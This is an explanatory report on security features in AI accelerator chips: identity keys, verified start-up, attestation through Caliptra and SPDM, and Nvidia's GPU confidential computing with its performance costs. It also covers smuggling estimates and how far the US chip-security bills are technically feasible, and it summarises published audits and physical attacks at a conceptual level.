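# Technical standards for security features in AI chips, and how they relate to regulation

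## AI chips, security features, standards and mandates

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The leading data-centre models have security features, which are functions in the chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls it) that protect the chip or prove something about it. Industry consortia and government agencies write technical standards for some of these features, and companies mostly decide for themselves whether to follow them. Since 2025, members of the US Congress have proposed a legal requirement for a way to check where exported chips are, although no agreed standard for such a check exists. Whether standards should come before such a requirement or develop alongside it depends partly on what the chips can do today and partly on terms that engineers and legislators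 use differently.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and the other large designers are Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI computing, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes the processors for nearly every design except Huawei's. TSMC packages each processor with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. By late 2025 the five designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of these chips and over 66% of their computing capacity.

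The package goes onto a circuit board, which goes into a server alongside ordinary processors (CPUs) that run the operating system and send work to the accelerator. The data centre also supplies network switches, storage, cooling and power delivery, which Epoch AI counts separately from the chips. In 2024 Nvidia launched a liquid-cooled design that connects 72 of its Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, an older name still used for its AI chips) with 36 CPUs in a single unit. An AI chip's security therefore also depends on the hardware around it. For example, on Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, a protected area on the server's CPU checks the signed reports that the GPU produces.

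Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its filing for fiscal 2026, lists among its direct customers distributors, server makers, cloud providers, AI developers and system integrators, who assemble complete installations for others. Nvidia has to estimate where much of its product ends up, and it attributes 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe. The company best placed to build a feature into a chip may therefore be several sales away from the chip's user. The legislative drafts reflect this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, would exempt a company that only fabricates chips to another company's design.

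### The security features

An identity key is a secret number that the manufacturer fixes into a chip so that the chip can sign messages and a recipient can tell it from every other chip. In verified start-up, or secure boot, the chip checks the signature on its firmware and runs only what the manufacturer has signed. Attestation builds on both features. The device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and another party checks the statement. These features all rely on a root of trust, the small part of a chip that users must trust without proof because every other check depends on it. Memory and link encryption scrambles data while it is in memory or traveling between chips. It supports confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a hardware-protected area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading it.

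AI chips and other products already include these features. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that related mechanisms keep unauthorised applications off iPhones and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised its data-centre chips.

Other features interest governments more but are less mature. Location verification narrows down where a chip could be, usually by timing its signed reply to a server at a known place (a landmark server). Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip cannot be far from the server. Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs. An operating licence is a signed digital permission the chip needs to keep working; if nobody renews it, the chip slows down or stops. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such mechanisms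 on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated location checks that rely on software timing "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. On-chip metering and hardware-enforced licences were rated one step lower, among ideas that still lack working prototypes.

The American bills use a wider term, "chip security mechanism". Huizenga's amendment counts on-site audits and inventories among the mechanisms, so a company might comply by sending people to count servers, without adding a feature to the chip.

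### Four kinds of "standard"

An interface specification defines which messages parts exchange, in what order, and in what format. One example is SPDM, a protocol through which a device can present its attestation. It is designed to let one company's server query another company's chip.

A security requirement states what a product must achieve or resist. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, lists several documents of this kind on its *Hardware Security* programme page, including guidelines for protecting servers' start-up firmware against unauthorised modification. NIST's guidelines do not by themselves bind chip companies.

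Laboratories use test methods to check whether a product meets a requirement. For chips, these methods are often underdeveloped. One example is the measurement of power side-channel leakage, in which a chip's electricity consumption reveals traces of secret data. According to NIST, measuring this leakage accurately now requires a finished chip and millions of recorded power traces. The agency plans tools that would estimate it at the design stage. NIST also says that adequate measures of effectiveness do not yet exist for some techniques against tampering and copying.

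Legislators also use the word "standard" for a binding government rule. The long title of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, describes a bill to require the Secretary of Commerce "to issue standards with respect to ...". The operative text does not use the word, and instead lists what the Secretary "shall require" of any covered chip before export. Readers could mistake these requirements for voluntary guidance, because the Commerce Department houses both NIST, which writes such guidance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

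A voluntary standard and a mandate differ in legal force, though their technical content can be identical. A voluntary consensus standard is a specification that participants agree on in an open process and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. A mandate is a legal duty to include a feature or achieve a result. One arrangement between the two is a safe harbour, in which the law sets the required result and treats anyone who follows a named standard as having achieved it, but allows other ways to comply. The European Union's version is called a presumption of conformity.

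Conformity assessment is the process of establishing whether a product complies. It covers testing, inspection and certification, which can be done by the manufacturer, the buyer or an independent body. The assessor needs a requirement to check against and a method for checking. An interface specification is not enough on its own, because two chips can both send correctly formed attestation messages while one of them stores its identity key where an attacker can read it. The assessor also needs a threat model, which states the attackers and attacks the feature is meant to withstand. Passing a test against remote attackers gives a regulator very little evidence that the feature would withstand physical tampering by the chip's owner.

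### Why governments take an interest

One worry is theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model without paying to train it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, export controls in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule covered weights as well as chips before the Commerce Department withdrew the rule.

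Most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. So a developer's weights and a customer's data are often on machines that another company's staff can access. Attestation and confidential computing exist largely for this situation, and they have a commercial market whether or not any government asks for them.

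The Chip Security Act mainly addresses diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

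The published figure combines two estimates. The first, from the export side, starts with public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is a guess, with a median of about 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, and the estimate is inversely proportional to it. The median estimate is about 530,000. The second, from the Chinese side, multiplies the number of grey-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), with an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. Its median is about 700,000. The published figure is higher than the simple average of the two medians because both distributions have long upper tails.

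Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. The US Justice Department's case against employees of the server maker Supermicro contributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is in dispute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 imported chips. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If the later count is right, the alleged total would drop by about two-fifths, though Epoch AI's model had already allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

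Other estimates are similar, but some build on the same work. CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, using press reports and listings on Chinese marketplaces, which it called patchy. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market also draws on it. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Direct evidence of buyers is much rarer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and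 January 2026. Large-scale smuggling therefore seems well established, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about five.

These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese companies rent over the internet. As Grunewald explains, this is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Location verification would not prevent it, because the chips are in their declared locations.

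### Three meanings of "feasible"

The Senate bill would require location verification by techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Huizenga's amendment calls for the Secretary to recommend mechanisms that are "technically feasible, cost-effective" and good for American technology leadership. Neither text defines "feasible", and people who disagree about whether a feature is feasible often mean different things by the word.

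A claim that a security feature works may mean that it works when everybody cooperates. In an example from outside the chip, Ansari describes software that distinguishes AI training from other computing by its power and network use. The software has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.

They may mean that it withstands an owner who wants to defeat it. This is much harder to achieve, because the owner has physical access to the chip and as much time as needed. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial security features are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and estimated that adequate hardening would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. Ansari argues for a more modest goal than a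 tamper-proof chip, which is a chip on which tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. Such a chip is easier to build, but it only helps where inspectors can get in.

Or they may mean that a company can run the feature across a whole fleet at acceptable cost. One estimate that Ansari cites puts the cost of several dozen landmark servers for location checks below $1 million over several years. Failed checks could cost more. If one compliant chip in a thousand failed, a fleet of a million would produce a thousand cases to investigate. An analyst quoted in Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) says that a chip design started today yields no silicon for three years. Anything quicker therefore has to work through firmware or software on existing designs. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power added each quarter doubles about every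 nine months. If that continues, a rule that covered only new chips would reach around half of all AI computing power within nine months of taking effect.

The Senate bill does separate these questions in one place, the list of what the Commerce Department must study before adding further mechanisms. Reliability, susceptibility to tampering, cost, and the estimated cost of defeating each method at scale are distinct items there. The last item matters for smuggling because smugglers can afford to pay for attacks. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. For an H100 at its release price of $34,000, that leaves a margin of $17,000 to $34,000 per chip, which an attack costing a few hundred dollars per chip would barely reduce.

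## Caliptra and SPDM: an industry standard for chip identity and start-up

No law requires an AI chip to prove what firmware it runs, but Caliptra offers chipmakers a common way to provide that proof. It is an open design for a root of trust that they can build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all buy or sell AI chips, founded it in 2022 at the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body whose members share data-centre hardware designs. That December, Caliptra joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation consortium for open hardware, according to RISC-V International's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022). OCP still publishes the major revisions of the specification, and the CHIPS Alliance hosts the code. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the hardware design for the current revision, 2.1, in October 2025.

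The companion standard, SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), comes from DMTF, a non-profit association of companies that writes standards for managing computers. The current version is 1.4.0 (DMTF, *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, 2025). A chip can sign its SPDM replies with keys that Caliptra creates.

### From a fixed secret to a certificate

Caliptra creates its keys using DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a method from another consortium, the Trusted Computing Group. DICE combines a secret unique to the device with measurements of its firmware, so modified firmware receives different keys (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, *Mjolnir*, 2026). Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash.

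Under the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the maker burns an encrypted random seed into one-time fuses at the factory. Each time the chip powers up from cold, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed, derives the chip's permanent identity key and erases the decrypted seed, which firmware cannot read. The maker's certificate authority signs a certificate for this key, so anyone who trusts the maker can recognise the chip.

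The buyer can then add its own randomness to two 16-byte slots of one-time fuses. Caliptra derives a second identity key from the factory secret and the contents of these slots. A thief who copied the factory secret before delivery could imitate the factory identity but not the new one. The buyer still has to register the new key over a connection the thief can't intercept, because at that point the buyer can authenticate the key only through the factory identity.

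Firmware comes next. Caliptra's first code sits in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after fabrication. The ROM code checks the signatures on the two layers of firmware above it, then starts the first layer, which starts the second, called the runtime. Write $S_0$ for the secret behind the buyer's identity key, $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the two layers, $h$ for the hash and $c$ for security settings, such as whether debugging is on. Then

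$$S_1 = f(S_0,\ h(F_1),\ c) \qquad S_2 = f(S_1,\ h(F_2))$$

where $f$ is a one-way function, so nobody who holds $S_2$ can work back to $S_1$. The chip makes a signing key from each secret. Each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's key, and that certificate records the hash of the firmware that will use the key. The first layer also withholds $S_1$ from the runtime. Anyone who checks the chain therefore starts from the maker's certificate and passes through the permanent identity, the buyer's identity and the first layer before reaching the runtime.

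Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip. OpenTitan, another open design, is a separate security chip that ships in Chromebooks. It starts up in a similar way to Caliptra. Its ROM code authenticates the first stage of code that can be changed, which then authenticates the owner's firmware and limits what that firmware can access. CHIPS Alliance favors the embedded design because, it argues, an attacker with reasonable skill can insert a device into the wiring between a separate security chip and the parts it monitors, and so keep the chip from detecting a change. Wiring inside a processor is much harder to reach.

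Caliptra still depends on the chip in which it is embedded. In the original arrangement, now called passive mode, Caliptra measures its own firmware, but the rest of the processor hashes the remaining firmware and sends the results to Caliptra. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Caliptra Security Assessment* that the real starting point of trust is then whichever part of the processor loads Caliptra's firmware. CHIPS Alliance's table of threats includes a processor that sends Caliptra manipulated measurements, but lists no countermeasure. Revision 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra authorises the other firmware before that firmware runs.

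### One exchange, and one altered line

Suppose a cloud customer wants to check a GPU before sending it model weights, and the GPU's maker has published 7c1e… as the hash of its current runtime firmware. (The values are invented.) The exchange goes as follows:

1. The customer's server asks for the chip's certificates and checks every signature in the chain, up to the maker's own certificate.
2. The server sends a random number that it has never used before.
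3. The chip returns its measurements, 7c1e… among them, with a signature that covers both the measurements and the random number.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key in the last certificate, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the measurements with the published values.

Suppose a data centre employee alters one line of the runtime so that it no longer wipes memory between customers. The hash becomes e904…. Normally the altered firmware never runs, because it doesn't match the list of approved files the maker has signed, and the employee doesn't have the key needed to sign a new one.

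A more capable attacker might disturb the chip's voltage just as the ROM code checks the signature, so that the altered firmware runs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this the most common physical attack on verified start-up. But if the chip still hashes the file correctly, $S_2$ comes out differently, and the certificate for the resulting key contains e904…. The firmware could put 7c1e… in its reply, but that wouldn't match the certificate. Replaying yesterday's genuine reply wouldn't work either, because it contains yesterday's random number. The attacker would have to corrupt the hashing too, or find a flaw in the ROM code, which no earlier stage checks.

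Legitimate firmware updates can also cause attestation to fail. If the customer's list of accepted hashes predates the update, the server rejects a healthy chip. An old release with a known vulnerability is more dangerous, because its signature is valid and its hash is still on the list. Rollback protection makes the chip refuse firmware below a minimum version number, but someone must also delete the old hash from the server's list. A government that relied on attestation would need to decide who maintains that list and how quickly they must update it.

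### Place, owner and use

In the example, the customer both judges the evidence and acts on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, separates these jobs in an architecture called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). The chip is the attester, and a verifier compares its evidence with reference values. A relying party then uses the result to decide, for example, whether to release a decryption key. *CoVE* (2023), a proposal for confidential computing on processors with the open RISC-V instruction set, names RATS as a framework for checking measurements in this way. An export-control agency could be a relying party without handling firmware hashes, provided it trusted whoever ran the verifier, which might well be the chip's maker.

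The IETF also has a format for the signed evidence, the Entity Attestation Token, which includes an optional field for latitude and longitude. The signature on a token shows only which device reported the coordinates and that nobody changed them afterwards. A device that takes its position from software or an antenna under its owner's control will sign false coordinates if the owner supplies them. Checking an exported chip's location therefore requires independent evidence, such as the time its signed reply takes to arrive.

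Caliptra has an ownership feature called owner authorisation. The buyer signs the firmware alongside the maker, and the chip attests to a hash of the buyer's public keys. This identifies whoever holds the keys, so the attestation doesn't change if the buyer sells the server to a smuggler and hands over the keys as well.

Measurements of firmware and settings also reveal very little about how a chip is used, since the same signed firmware can run a weather model or train a frontier language model. A smuggled GPU running its maker's firmware would pass every check in the worked exchange, in any country. The exporter does get an identity that is hard to forge. If the chip responds, the exporter can use that identity to look up which customer bought it, and any location check needs this identification first.

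### Who writes the specifications

Much of the pressure for a common design came from large buyers. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written after the 2022 launch, traces the project to Microsoft and Google wanting different forms of root of trust from their suppliers. It predicted that both would require Caliptra in all the compute, networking and storage-controller chips they buy. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* later reported that Google was putting the design into its own chips and working with suppliers to include it in theirs. Microsoft and Google are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, so their purchasing contracts could spread a security feature through much of the market without legislation. However, the contracts would only require features that the buyers want. Both companies have a commercial reason to check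 that firmware is genuine, but no obvious commercial reason to pay for a feature that helps a government locate their chips.

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation for chip designers, meetings are open to all, and contributors need only sign a free agreement that licenses their work to the project. Anyone may build the result into a chip under the Apache 2.0 licence. But a committee of the four founding companies decides, by a three-quarters vote, major technical disputes, governance and the licensing of the Caliptra trademark. If each company has one vote, any three can overrule the fourth. Later participants such as Marvell, ASPEED and Nuvoton, which appear on Antmicro's *Caliptra* page, can propose changes but have no seat on the committee.

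DMTF also publishes its drafts. Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec* (2019) announced an early work-in-progress version in May 2019. In December 2024, DMTF published a draft of version 1.4 marked "This document is not a standard" and invited comments from any reader. The final text followed five months later. In February 2026, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, adopted the protocol family as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), nearly seven years after the first public draft.

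The Trusted Computing Group, by contrast, let only its members read the latest draft of one DICE specification when Kisliakov and colleagues reviewed Caliptra in 2023. The reviewers therefore had to audit Caliptra's open code against an outdated edition of the specification it was meant to implement.

Intellectual property is less settled for SPDM than for Caliptra's code. DMTF lets members and non-members reproduce its specifications, but warns that implementing parts of them may require rights under third parties' patents. A company that needs rights to such a patent today can negotiate with the patent holder or leave the feature out. If a law made the feature compulsory, the patent holder would have much more bargaining power.

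A legislator would also have to specify which edition applies. DMTF's version list shows new releases in the SPDM 1.2 and 1.3 series in December 2025, seven months after 1.4.0 came out. Caliptra's online specification for revision 2.1 is even less settled, because it changes along with the code. In several places it contains the note "FIXME" where a link, section name or picture should be.

Products stay compatible largely because companies share code. DMTF's *libspdm*, a reference implementation, supports SPDM versions 1.0 to 1.4, so companies can test their devices against the same program. Caliptra's founders go further and ask chipmakers to use its hardware design and firmware unmodified. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), describes the checks before each release: engineers from the founding companies validate the design, outside firms use mathematical methods to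 verify properties of it, and the project publishes the tests with their coverage reports. The complete Caliptra block uses about 1.64 million logic gates, 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. This is a tiny fraction of a data-centre GPU, so chip area is unlikely to deter companies from adopting Caliptra.

The larger obstacle is how long adoption takes. The project's roadmap dates the version 1.0 design to February 2024, about two years after the founders began, version 2.0 to April 2025 and version 2.1 to that September. Chips built with each design come later. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding a hardware change to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would then stay useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. By those estimates, if every chip designer had started work the day version 1.0 appeared,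 chips without Caliptra would stop being useful for frontier development between late 2027 and early 2032. The range is wide mostly because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules.

It is hard to tell from company announcements which AI accelerators contain Caliptra today. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no chips. When AMD, a Caliptra founder, announced its MI400 series of AI GPUs in July, it listed secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but mentioned neither Caliptra nor SPDM (AMD, 2026). Nvidia, another founder, has offered attestation since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), it described extending this to racks in which dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches must be attested as one system. These chips may still contain the standard parts, but outsiders, including regulators, can't assume that a company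 follows a standard because it helped to write it.

### What reviewers and bug hunters have found

In 2023, OCP started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), a programme of independent firmware reviews. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), an outside firm first writes or checks a threat model for the product. It then reviews the firmware at up to three levels: flaws in a single component, flaws in how components interact, and resistance to physical attack. The vendor fixes what it can, the firm tests again, and the vendor may ask for a short public report.

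S.A.F.E. reviews do not give a pass or fail. The short report is published only if the vendor asks, though a vendor must have it published to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. The published reports therefore probably make the industry look somewhat better than it is, and a missing report could mean a bad result or no review. OCP has since added a set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., for reviewers to check against. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, this lets a review confirm compliance, whereas before it could only record that a review had taken place.

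Caliptra went through an S.A.F.E. review before its first full release. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group, whose reviewers, Kisliakov and colleagues, spent 30 person-days examining the firmware in August and September 2023. They found 26 issues, of which two were high-risk and half were informational. By mid-October the project had fixed 25 of them and accepted the risk of the remaining minor one.

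One of the high-risk flaws would have defeated the example exchange above. Caliptra shared its hashing engine with the rest of the processor and did not confirm its lock on the engine in a single indivisible step. A malicious component elsewhere on the chip could exploit this gap to make Caliptra verify a clean firmware file (7c1e… in the example) and then run a different one (e904…).

The reviewers were less satisfied with the defences against voltage glitches and similar attacks. These defences covered only part of the ROM code and none of the later firmware. The reviewers compared adding more of them in software to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended sensors in the silicon instead. But the specification leaves physical countermeasures to each chipmaker, and it excludes attacks that remove the lid of the chip's package. Two products with identical Caliptra code may therefore differ greatly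 in how well they resist physical attacks by an owner with a laboratory. This matters more to an export-control agency than to a cloud customer, whose provider has guards and a reputation to protect.

A 2023 review also provides little evidence about code written since. MacDonald and colleagues, some of whom had worked on these projects at Google, built a system of AI agents that reads root-of-trust code alongside each project's own threat model and tries to write tests that reproduce suspected flaws. As a benchmark, they collected 34 known security-relevant bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, all of which the maintainers had fixed after March 2026, when the AI models' training data ended. Fifteen involved authorisation, authentication, signature checks or timing gaps between a check and the use of its result. In one Caliptra bug they describe, the runtime accepted privileged commands from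 unprivileged callers, who could then read or write memory at addresses they chose. The agents found 10 of the 34 bugs with one model and 17 with a stronger one.

Maintainers confirmed 64 of the agents' findings in newer code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT (open firmware for security chips that check a server's other parts) as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The number of distinct flaws is probably lower, because MacDonald and colleagues did not merge duplicates across repeated scans of Caliptra's runtime, which produced 37 of the 64. They also counted missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. Many more bugs probably remain, since repeated scans kept finding new problems. In five runs with the same model, 16 of 25 issues appeared only once.

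The maintainers' disagreement is perhaps the most awkward result for anyone who hopes to turn such reviews into a compliance test. At least two Caliptra maintainers labelled each of 56 findings without knowing which system had produced it. They were experts on the same code and had a written threat model, but they agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance once the researchers corrected for how often each gave each answer. One maintainer rejected 15 of the 56 as false alarms and another rejected 32, mostly because the second gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own.

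Vendors can fix most of these bugs with a firmware update. Flaws in the ROM code or the circuit design remain in every chip already made, so there is reason to look for them before fabrication. Three root-of-trust projects now run the agents on proposed code changes, and the agents scanned more than 800 changes in four months.

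## Nvidia's confidential computing: a security feature under physical attack

Attestation lets a cloud customer check which firmware a GPU runs, but the server's operators could still read the customer's model weights in memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. Nvidia opened it to early users of its H100 in July 2023 and released it generally in February 2024. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first commercial version for GPUs. It is probably the most ambitious security feature on any AI chip on sale today, so it gives a fair idea of how much a government could ask of existing products.

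### How a virtual machine comes to trust a GPU

Cloud providers divide a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A control program called the hypervisor runs them and can normally read their memory. For a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential computing depends on this protection because the customer's code and data start out in the virtual machine, and the driver that controls the GPU also runs there.

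Nvidia has published overviews of the design but leaves many details out. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting the communication between an H100 and its drivers and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the same start-up from the company's side. It goes roughly as follows:

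1. The server's operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware wipes the memory and sets up a firewall that keeps the rest of the server out of a protected region.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU. The two agree on a shared secret and derive the session keys from it (44 of them on an H100).
3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates and signed measurements, much as in the Caliptra example. It gets the reference values and the revocation status of the certificates from Nvidia's servers.
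4. If everything matches, the user allows programs to run on the GPU.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts data with a session key and puts it in a staging area in ordinary memory. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside the protected region, and results come back the same way. The encryption uses a counter that changes with every message, so sending the same data twice produces two different ciphertexts (encrypted outputs), and an attacker who replays an old message gets an error.

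Data inside the GPU is unencrypted. Only the firewall protects it there, as Yin and Wang (2026) point out in *The Serialized Bridge*. The GPU's memory shares a package with the processor, so the wires between them are much harder to reach than wires on a circuit board.

Gu and colleagues found gaps in the protection, though none that exposed a customer's data. They tried about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 in confidential mode, and 1,042 still returned values to the host. Nvidia has not documented what most of these registers do. The staging area also held some unencrypted bookkeeping data, which a malicious operator could use to follow the GPU's activity and perhaps to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The team could not examine the part of Nvidia's software that moves most customer data, because it is closed-source.

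Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies the identity keys, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A regulator using this system would depend on the company it regulates at every step, even though the session uses an open protocol.

### Link encryption, device assignment and newer chips

The staging area slows data down and complicates the software. Two specifications from PCI-SIG, the consortium that maintains the PCI Express (PCIe) standard for connecting CPUs and GPUs, together make the staging area unnecessary. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic on the link in hardware and detects changes to it. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a confidential virtual machine accepts a device. "TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for this kind of hardware-protected area.

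Under TDISP, a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU over SPDM, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to trust the GPU. If it does, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support TDISP.

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* presented this as an option for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, when combined with suitable CPUs, firmware and drivers. But according to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for Nvidia's version 590 driver list only the staging method for both generations. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. If a law passed in 2025 had required IDE and TDISP, it would therefore have required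 finished specifications that Nvidia's drivers did not yet support.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink. Nvidia removed NVLink encryption from Hopper's multi-GPU mode to improve performance, and instead assigned all eight GPUs in each server to a single customer. Blackwell encrypts these links, so customers can share a server's GPUs.

| Mode | GPUs per virtual machine | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
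|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" | All 8 in the server | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Blackwell's sharing leaves a gap in the attestation. The cloud provider runs the software that controls the NVLink switches, and Yin and Wang found that a customer cannot yet verify that software or the routes it programs. This gap will probably matter more as confidential computing covers more hardware together. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises it across a whole rack for the next generation, Rubin.

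### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown on Blackwell range from about 1% to 40%, mostly because of differences in software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with the protection on and off on a single server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference (running a trained model) lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while standard configurations lost 30–40%. Training on all eight GPUs lost 10–13%, entirely from encrypting the traffic between them.

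Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% for inference on the newer B300. The GPU computed at 99.8% of its normal speed, but a single program could move data between the CPU and the GPU at only about a fifth of the usual rate, because encrypted transfers queue behind one another. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test, and a redesigned loader cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4. They ran most tests only once, so small differences mean little. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300, because a faster GPU finishes computing sooner and the slow transfers take up more of the total time.

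NVIDIA reports "minimal performance overheads" for inference, which is consistent with the best results of Asad and Grunseid. Lost performance is therefore a weak objection to requiring confidential computing for inference, as long as operators have time to tune their software. The objection is stronger for training, where the loss is roughly equivalent to removing one GPU in every eight to ten. Neither pair measured encrypted traffic between servers, and frontier training runs use thousands of servers.

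### Three vendors, three threat models

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the threat model covers software attacks, replayed data and "basic physical attacks", but not "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service. Gu and colleagues say it excludes opening the chip's package to probe its wiring or memory, which is difficult and often destroys the chip.

The boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks is not entirely clear. Nvidia says it aims to stop data or code from leaking through interposers, which are devices inserted into a connection to record or alter its traffic. This goal covers connections to PCIe and to DDR, the type of memory that servers attach to their CPUs. But Nvidia leaves the protection of that memory to the CPU vendors, and both Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks on it. Intel dates its exclusion to a 2021 publication, and AMD refers to a table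 in its SEV-SNP technical paper. A buyer who read only Nvidia's threat model would therefore have expected protection that neither CPU vendor had promised.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, summarised two attacks that used this gap. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, and researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. Both attacks used interposers costing between $50 and $1,000 to defeat memory encryption and attestation on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

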